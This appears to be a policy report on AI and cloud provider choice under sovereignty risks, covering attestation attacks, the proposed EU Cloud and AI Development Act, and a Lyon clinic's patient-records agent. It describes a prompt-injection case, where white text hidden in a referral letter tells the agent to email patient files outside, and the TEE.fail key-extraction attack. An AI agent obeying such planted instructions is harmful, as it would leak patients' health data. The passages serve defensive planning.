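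The main weakness of confidential computing is physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers in the United States published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a device built from less than $1,000 of parts. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. From these recordings, the researchers worked out the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected area. An attacker with an Intel attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's version of confidential computing. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. A remote hacker can't attach such a device, but a cloud company can attach one to any of its own machines,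 and a government might order it to.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models after training. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none was rated adequate against a company running the model with a state's resources behind it. The paper is about how governments could oversee AI, but some of these methods rely on attestation, which a customer would also rely on to check a host. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

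Customers also have to trust the chip makers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and a government that obtained their signing keys could forge attestation reports without accessing a server. No government order for these keys is publicly known.

### Local operators and domestic providers

A customer can also choose a provider that fewer governments have legal power over. Some local companies, such as S3NS and Bleu in France, run American cloud technology. If Thales's staff run the S3NS machines and Google has no access to them, an American order to Google should produce no customer data. Google also sells a cloud that can run without any outside connection. Amazon and Microsoft keep ownership of their European clouds and offer commitments instead. Amazon plans to have only EU citizens run its sovereign cloud, and Microsoft has pledged to contest any order to suspend its European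 operations.

A local operator protects against a cutoff better than such pledges do, but only for a time. If the US government barred Google from supplying S3NS, the installed software could keep running, but without updates it would accumulate unrepaired security flaws. Customers of these clouds can also expect higher prices and fewer models.

A fully domestic provider may have a weaker model, but it doesn't have to cost more. Mistral's basic paid plan cost less than ChatGPT's in 2025. The bookkeeper gets better recourse with a domestic provider, but less protection from the French police. She should check whether it has foreign subsidiaries, because a judge in Ontario relied partly on OVH's Canadian business to justify an order for data in Europe.

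### Running an open-weight model

If the bookkeeper runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no provider holds her prompts. Investigators have to get them from her, usually with a search warrant, so she will probably know. An export control can't remove the copy she has, though it might keep her from getting the next version.

Small models run on a good laptop. To run a better model, she might buy a €3,000 workstation, which comes to €83 a month over three years. Electricity adds about €11 a month if the machine draws 300 watts for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, at €0.25 per kilowatt-hour. The total is almost five times the price of a €20 monthly subscription, probably for a weaker model. The largest open-weight models need a server that might cost €300,000, or €6,250 a month over four years before power and staff. That would pay for about 310 subscriptions, so it makes sense only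 for a large organisation.

She would also have nobody to ask for a refund. An injury claim might fail too, because the EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. She would be responsible for security, and for a small practice, a stolen laptop is probably a greater danger than an American warrant. If she turns on web search, her queries leave the machine again.

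### The measures compared

The costs in the table are rough and depend on the product. "No change" means the measure leaves the customer's position about the same.

| Measure | Cost | Recourse | State access | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending less data | Minutes per file | No change | Less content to hand over; account records remain | No change |
| Zero data retention | Business contract; some features lost | Harder to prove a claim without one's own copies | Past chats are gone; future ones can be captured | No change |
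| Regional processing | About 10% more | A local site for regulators | The provider's home state can still order disclosure | No change |
| Customer-held keys | Over $1,000 a month for dedicated hardware | No change | Protects stored files but not prompts in use | No change |
| Confidential computing | 4–8% less output per chip | No change | Protects prompts in use, except from physical attacks or forged reports | No change |
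| Local operator of foreign technology | Higher price; fewer models | A local company to sue | Foreign supplier's state largely excluded; operator's own state included | Service may continue for a time without updates |
| Domestic provider | Possibly a weaker model | Strongest | Easier for the user's own state | Foreign chips or models can still be cut off |
| Open-weight model on one's own machines | About €3,000 to €300,000 | No provider to claim against | Investigators must come to the user | Existing copy keeps working |

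### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Some governments want to make safeguards like these a condition of public contracts. France already does for sensitive government data. Its SecNumCloud certification requires a cloud provider to be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU law, according to Geist (2026). The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, would create an EU-wide scale of four "assurance levels".

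The table gives the main criteria. Those for levels 1 to 3 come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and those for level 4 from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by lawyers at Covington.

| Level | Main requirements | Foreign owner | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, servers and customer data in the EU | Allowed, unless its home state makes it report software flaws before anyone has exploited them | Provider's own assessment |
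| 2 | Staff also in the EU; no training of foreign companies' AI on customer data | Allowed if safeguards prevent foreign access, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions | Independent audit |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Independent audit |
| 4 | Provider controls all its software; "high" security certificate | Barred | Independent audit |

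The level 1 rule on software flaws looks aimed at China, which requires companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours. American companies should be able to meet level 1, but level 2 would be difficult. Customer-held keys might satisfy the condition on data access, but a European subsidiary would also have to show that its American parent can't make it apply US sanctions. For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country only if, among other things, that country can't force cloud providers to disrupt their service. American law allows this, so the United States would not qualify today.

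All public bodies in the EU would have to use services that meet at least level 1. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, each member state would identify which public activities matter for public order, in fields such as energy, health, defence and policing, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes this as wide national discretion under close Commission oversight, since the Commission could change a level it thought wrong. A public body that had to switch services would have at most 12 months to do so. It could buy a service outside the scheme if no suitable one existed or the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors could make the same assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so.

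The bookkeeper would have no duties under the Act, but she could look up certified services in a public register. Customers could also claim compensation if a provider's breach of the Act caused them a loss. The authority of the member state where the provider has its main establishment would enforce the Act.

The criteria don't cover chips. The Act would treat online access to an AI system as a cloud service but would not cover the system itself or its underlying model. A level 4 cloud could therefore apparently run on Nvidia processors and serve an American model. A ministry using Fable 5 through such a cloud would still have lost access to it in June.

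The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council decide on it on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Members of Parliament backed its aims on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), but a week later the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. Most of it would apply a year after entry into force, so public bodies are unlikely to face the new rules before 2028.

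### Arguments for and against the Act

The Commission's case starts from EU companies' share of their own cloud market, which fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies hold over 70%. The Commission argues that this exposes public services to foreign data demands and sudden disruption, and that the "sovereign" products American companies sell in Europe solve neither problem. It also has an industrial interest, since one of its stated objectives is to increase European providers' market share by 2035. Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to give some credit for European technology, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120.

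The US government has campaigned against such rules all year. In a cable dated 18 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to lobby against foreign limits on how American technology companies handle data. Reuters saw the cable, and CP24 published its report as *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). According to the cable, as quoted by PYMNTS, these limits would "increase costs and cybersecurity risks" and restrict AI and cloud services. Diplomats were to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum instead, according to techpartner.news' *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*. The United States, Japan, Canada and others set up the forum in 2022 to keep data moving between countries. After the June order, Washington also sent its embassies talking points to counter the idea of a "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem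 Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*.

In a second cable, dated 23 November, Washington told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December (EconoTimes, 2026). It also warned that French certification and the EU proposal could shut American companies out of some government contracts, according to *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Washington's interests in the dispute therefore include both its companies' sales and its own access to evidence. It can fairly point out that American police generally need a warrant to read customers' data, but that doesn't address the worry about cutoffs, which the June order made much stronger.

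The technology industry objects mainly to unequal treatment. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, sets out the Computer & Communications Industry Association's view that the Act is discriminatory and could fragment the market. The association's members include Amazon and Google. American suppliers have a lot of business at stake, since the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission figure cited by Inside Global Tech.

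The cost of the Act is uncertain because member states have yet to decide which public services would need a higher level. The Commission expects most would not need the highest levels. But its Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews draft proposals, asked it to add the costs of moving between providers to the summary table of costs and benefits, because they affect the total.

Other critics think the Act would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build open European alternatives. One of their objections is to the "public order" test. A town library or tax office that fails it could stay at level 1, where a cloud owned by an American company is acceptable.

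Chavez doubts that ownership rules are worth years of work and billions of euros, since services would still run on American chips and software. He suggests a test of the Commission's motives. If Washington bound itself by law to limit cutoffs and data demands, and American services still couldn't qualify for the Commission's levels, the levels would be industrial policy. The test seems fair, but it can't be applied until Washington makes that commitment.

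## Choosing a provider for an agent that handles sensitive data

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, accounts and stored memory. A bookkeeper using a chatbot chooses which tax file to paste in, whereas an agent picks which files to open. Choosing an agent's provider therefore means choosing who may see everything the agent can open.

Suppose a clinic in Lyon wants an agent to handle 2,000 patient records a day. When a family doctor emails a referral, the agent reads the letter, finds the patient's file, books a scan, asks the insurer to approve it and texts the patient. The patients have no say in the choice of provider and may never learn that an agent read their files.

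### What an agent adds to a chat

To find one referral letter, the agent needs access to a mailbox that also holds test results, complaints and messages about staff. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, considers it a sign of a poorly built agent when the agent is connected to databases its task doesn't need.

An agent also stores data from past tasks. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), distinguishes working memory from logs. Working memory holds information the agent reuses, such as facts about a user, past cases and rules for a task, while logs record what each component did. If a clinic uses one model for referrals, payroll and complaints, the model's logs contain personal data from all three. An order to the company running the model could then expose far more than one conversation.

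The agent needs passwords or access keys to act for the clinic, and some agents control the cursor and see the screen. Anyone who steals those credentials can open the mailbox directly. The agent also calls tools that other companies run, often in other countries.

### One referral and the companies that see it

The table follows a single referral. The companies are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.

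| Step | Company | What it receives | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter arrives | Email host | The letter and the rest of the mailbox | United States |
| The agent plans the task | Agent platform, a Berlin start-up | The whole task, memory, credentials and a year of logs | Germany |
| The model reads the letter | Model developer, on a cloud company's servers in Frankfurt | Each prompt, with extracts from the file | United States, for both |
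| The agent opens the patient's file | Host of the records system | The file | France |
| A tool translates a Portuguese letter | Author of a free add-on | The full letter | Singapore |
| The insurer approves the scan | Insurer | Diagnosis and type of scan | France |
| The patient gets a text | Messaging company | Name, phone number, appointment | Sweden |
| One request fails | Error-monitoring company | The failed request, perhaps with its text | United States |

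Nine companies in five countries have now seen some of the bookkeeper's data. If a doctor had pasted the letter into a chatbot, it would have gone to the provider and perhaps a cloud host.

The GDPR gives these companies different duties. Most are processors, which handle data on the clinic's behalf and need a contract with it. The insurer is a controller, which decides for itself why it uses the data. The AEPD gives a nearly identical example, in which a health facility's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer. The AEPD expects the organisation to document every data flow, name the third parties and identify each one's role. The clinic probably has no contract with the Singaporean translator and has not checked whether it may send health data there. Where transfers lack the safeguards the GDPR requires, the AEPD recommends redesigning the agent or choosing another.

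### What data protection authorities advise

The AEPD's most useful rule for the clinic comes from computer security. An agent should not do all of the following without human supervision:

- process information from sources the organisation doesn't control;
- access sensitive data;
- take actions automatically.

The clinic's agent would do all three, because anyone can email the clinic. An attacker could use white text to hide an instruction in a referral letter, telling the agent to send patient files to an outside address. A clerk should therefore approve every outgoing message. At ten seconds each, 2,000 approvals a day would take about five and a half hours. Clerks working at that speed may stop reading what they approve, which the AEPD also warns about. The software should at least highlight new addresses and attachments.

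The ICO's January 2026 report is not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The report's main point for the clinic is that organisations stay responsible for the agents they deploy. An agent has no legal personality, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations* notes, so the clinic couldn't blame the software, just as Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. The bookkeeper's first claim would therefore be against the clinic.

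On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned users and companies to keep OpenClaw and similar agents off sensitive systems, as reported in MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and give full access to their email, files and online services, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. Running the agent locally doesn't keep the data local, because it can still connect to outside models and services and use "skills" written by strangers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* (2026).

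On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for many American companies, announced that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages, and have now committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). The statement doesn't name the companies or cover government access, and the regulator is still discussing health data with them.

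None of these authorities tells organisations which country's provider to choose. They do require much of the information needed to choose one.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Classify the data by the harm its disclosure would do.
2. Map every company that receives it, including the tools.
3. Name the people or governments that might realistically want it.
4. Set limits that no saving can buy out.
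5. Compare the options that stay within the limits.
6. Test the fallback.
7. Record the decision and the assumptions behind it.
8. List the events that would reopen it.

Setting the limits before comparing prices makes it harder to adjust them later to fit the cheapest offer.

### The clinic's data, adversaries and limits

*IslandRun* (Malepati, 2025) proposes software that gives each request a sensitivity score and each machine a privacy score. A machine may take a request only if its privacy score is at least as high as the request's sensitivity score. In one example, a question about a 45-year-old diabetic patient scores 0.9. The user's laptop is busy and a private server scores only 0.8, so the request goes to a home server that scores 1. A general question about diabetes scores 0.3 and may go to a public cloud.

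This approach suits a clinic that mixes patient work with general questions. But the machines' owners set the privacy scores, and the protection fails if the classifier misses a sensitive request. *IslandRun* also bases its argument on the system's expected behaviour, not on hospital trials. The Lyon clinic can use a simpler rule because all 2,000 of its records are in the most sensitive class. This includes the bookings, since an appointment for a cancer scan reveals a good deal by itself.

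The clinic's most likely adversary is a criminal gang that steals records and demands a ransom. Foreign intelligence services may also care about a few patients, since Interpol has its headquarters in Lyon and the clinic may treat foreign police officers. French investigators matter less to this choice than they did to the bookkeeper's, because they can already seek records from the clinic itself. An American provider would give another government a way to seek the records, whereas a French one would not.

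How much data an order could reach depends on how long each company keeps it. If the model provider retains prompts for 30 days, it holds 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 records at any time. An order normally names an account, and all the clinic's patients are in the same one. A judge should narrow a warrant about one patient, but a preservation request could require the provider to keep all 60,000 records. The Berlin platform keeps logs for a year, so it would hold 730,000. Negotiating zero data retention with the model provider alone would not reduce the platform's larger store. The AEPD recommends a no-log policy for components such as the model, with the organisation keeping the content in its own separate logs.

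The risk of such an order is low, judging by Microsoft's three disclosures of foreign business customers' content in the second half of 2025. The clinic still sets these limits, because its patients would bear the harm:

- No outside company keeps patient text after finishing its step, except the host of the records system and companies with their own legal duty to keep it.
- Patient data goes to another country only if the GDPR's transfer rules allow it.
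- A person approves every outgoing message.
- Clerks can process urgent referrals by hand within an hour of a failure.

France also requires companies that store patient records for a clinic to hold a health-data hosting certificate. The large American cloud providers have it, so a certified host may still be American.

### The capability cost of staying domestic

If the clinic used a domestic service or its own machines, it would normally have to give up the strongest closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag by checking how long ago the leading closed models had reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

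The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and finds little difference on tasks that take under eight hours. Mozilla favours open models, but the finding is plausible for referrals, which take a clerk about three minutes. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in cybersecurity, which would matter if the clinic also used its model to look for flaws in its own systems.

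A French host could run Kimi for the clinic. Mistral's open-weight models would be weaker than Kimi, which leads that group. But few clinics could run Kimi themselves. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the size of its predecessor, Kimi K3, as 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A clinic with one such server would have to run a smaller, weaker model.

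Choosing a domestic provider also doesn't protect data from carelessness. *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, the annual data breach report from the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a major breach at the laboratory behind a national health screening programme, which exposed patients without any order from a foreign government. The authority also received a report that an employee of a family doctors' practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the rules, according to the IT news site Computable. Staff may do this more often if their clinic gives them a weak tool.

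A self-hosted system run by one engineer who works 220 days a year also has no expert available for the other 145 days. A large provider has people on call every night.

### Four options compared

The European option here is a French host running an open-weight model on machines it owns.

| Option | Whom the clinic can claim against | Governments with the easiest access | Effect of a US cutoff order |
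|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier provider | Irish subsidiary or US parent, under a business contract | United States; EU states through the Irish subsidiary | Model may disappear at once |
| French host | A company in reach of a French court | France and other EU states | Existing model keeps running; new chips may be harder to get |
| Chinese hosted service | A company in China | China | Little direct effect, but European regulators may restrict it |
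| Clinic's own server | Nobody, apart from the hardware seller | France, through the clinic | Existing model keeps running |

All figures in the cost table are assumed. The volume is 730,000 records a year. The American model costs 10 cents a record. The French host charges 60% of that, which is Mozilla's ratio of the best open model's price to the leading closed model's. The Chinese service charges 3 cents. The clinic's own server costs €300,000 over four years, plus €22,000 a year for electricity and €70,000 a year for an engineer. Correcting a mistake takes a clerk ten minutes and costs €5.

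| Option | Running cost | Error rate | Cost of errors | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier provider | €73,000 | 2% | €73,000 | €146,000 |
| French host | €43,800 | 3% | €109,500 | €153,300 |
| Chinese hosted service | €21,900 | 3% | €109,500 | €131,400 |
| Clinic's own server | €167,000 | 4% | €146,000 | €313,000 |

The Chinese service is the cheapest, at two cents a record less than the American provider. It does not meet the clinic's limit on transfers, because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, and European regulators have already objected to DeepSeek's transfers. The clinic decided in advance not to accept weaker data protection for its patients in exchange for a lower price.

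The American provider is only €7,300 cheaper than the French host if the French host's model gets 3% of records wrong. At 2.8% the two cost the same, and below that the French host is cheaper. At 3%, if each correction takes 20 minutes, the American provider is €43,800 cheaper.

The clinic can't settle this with a small trial. In a test of 200 old records, an error rate of 2% produces about four mistakes and a rate of 3% about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 3,800 records per model, or two days of the clinic's work. The clinic should remove the names first, since a trial also sends data to the provider.

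The clinic's limit on storage rules out the newest American model if it comes with 30-day retention, as Fable 5 did. An older American model with zero retention might make as many mistakes as the open one. At a 3% error rate, the American option costs €182,500, which is €29,200 more than the French host. So the clinic should choose the French host unless it can get the newest American model with zero retention and a trial confirms that it makes clearly fewer mistakes.

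Its own server would cost more than the French host, even if the server's model never made a mistake.

### Pricing a cutoff and a standby

If the clinic's agent stopped for 19 days, as Fable 5 did in June, clerks would have to process 2,000 records a day at three minutes each, which is 100 hours of work. At €30 an hour, that would cost €3,000 a day and €57,000 in total. The clinic couldn't hire a dozen clerks overnight, so scans would also be delayed. If one referral in ten is urgent, two clerks could handle each day's urgent referrals by hand in about five hours each.

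A standby model costs little to run. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). At that price, 8,000 test records a year would cost the clinic €16. Nearly all the expense is staff time for maintaining a second connection and running tests, which might come to €12,000 a year.

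On money alone, that standby pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a 19-day stoppage is above 21%, or about one every five years. That is higher than seems likely, since Anthropic's older models kept working in June. The clinic can get a cheaper standby by paying a second European host to run the same model, which would need far less retesting because the weights are identical. If this costs €5,000 a year, it breaks even at a yearly chance of 9%, or one stoppage in about 11 years. It also protects the clinic if a host goes bankrupt, which may be more likely than an American order against a French company.

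Buying a server only as a standby isn't worth the money, because at €75,000 a year before power and staff, it would cost more than having a 19-day stoppage every year.

### How the arrangement can fail

An untested fallback is little better than none, because the second host's access key may have expired, or the host may limit new customers to 100 requests an hour when the clinic needs 250 during an eight-hour day. Every quarter, the clinic should switch off its main provider for a few hours, send real work through the standby and have clerks process a batch by hand. The AEPD also advises keeping test cases with known correct results to check whether an update has changed the agent's behaviour.

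Software may also switch models or regions silently. Malepati describes systems that keep sensitive requests on local machines but send them to the cloud without warning when those machines run out of capacity. *IslandRun* refuses the request instead. The clinic should require the same, along with a fixed model version, a named region and an alert when neither is available. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check aliases (names such as "latest" that point to whichever model is current), routing rules and automatic fallbacks, and to check their data-handling promises before moving work to a substitute. An update can also send data to a new country, so the AEPD wants organisations to decide when updates go live and to be able to reverse them.

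The Singaporean translator is a tool provider that nobody had mapped. A clerk may have installed the add-on, or the agent may have found it while looking for a way to read Portuguese. The AEPD warns that agents could give consent or enter contracts on a user's behalf, so the clinic might face terms that no employee has read. A list of approved tools prevents this if the software blocks all others. Anthropic's July consumer privacy policy added details on what a connected service receives during multi-step tasks, but the clinic would have to check its own business terms.

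An agent can also give foreign staff access to a model they aren't allowed to use. Suppose an American hospital group owns a clinic, and the clinic's agent uses the group's account in Boston. If the US government again restricts a model to Americans, a French radiologist would still reach it by asking the agent a question. The logs might show only an American company calling an American model. To prevent this, the agent has to pass on the user's identity, and the group has to block the request before it reaches the model.

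### Recording and reopening the decision

The clinic's record can fit on two pages. It should include the map of companies, the limits, the model version, the assumed error rates and prices, the results of the last fallback test, and the name of the person who approved the choice. Because the choice depends on an error rate of 2.8%, the record should also include that number and who measures it. The clinic will probably also need a formal data protection impact assessment, since it processes health data on a large scale.

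Some events should reopen the decision immediately:

- A company in the chain changes its owner, subcontractors, retention period or processing region.
- The EU's Court of Justice annuls the Data Privacy Framework, which currently helps the American option pass the limit on transfers.
- A government restricts the model or the chips it runs on.
- The measured error rate crosses 2.8%.
- The clinic starts treating a new group of patients whom a foreign government may be interested in.

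The clinic should also review the choice every six months, because one release can change a 93-day lag. The AEPD suggests using an agent to watch suppliers' terms for changes, which is sensible because the terms are public and contain no patient data.

### A law firm and a journalist

A law firm in Lyon may need to protect client data from a different government in each case. If a client is under investigation in New York, an American provider exposes the data to demands from American authorities. The firm can record which countries are involved in each case and block providers from those countries. If French prosecutors are investigating a client, the firm's own server may be the best choice, because investigators would have to come to the firm for the data.

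The firm can also afford that server more easily than the clinic can. If it processes 300 documents on each of 220 working days, the €167,000 yearly cost comes to about €2.50 a document. That is more than the clinic's 23 cents a record, but a lawyer who charges €200 an hour earns €2.50 in 45 seconds. *IslandRun* includes a similar case, in which a firm keeps ten terabytes of case law on a private server, sends each question there and uploads nothing. The private server is no longer the better choice if its weaker model misses clauses that a stronger one would catch, since one missed clause could cost more than the server.

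The journalist investigating a French ministry had reason to prefer an American chatbot, but an American agent connected to her mailbox would read messages from sources who never agreed to it, and its logs could show whom she looked up and when. No source's name should reach any outside service. She can use the American agent for public documents and a small open-weight model on a separate, encrypted laptop for leaked ones. That laptop should stay offline and have no email account, because an agent with full access to a connected computer would bring back the risk the Dutch authority described. The small model will be much weaker than Kimi, so she will have to read the difficult documents herself.
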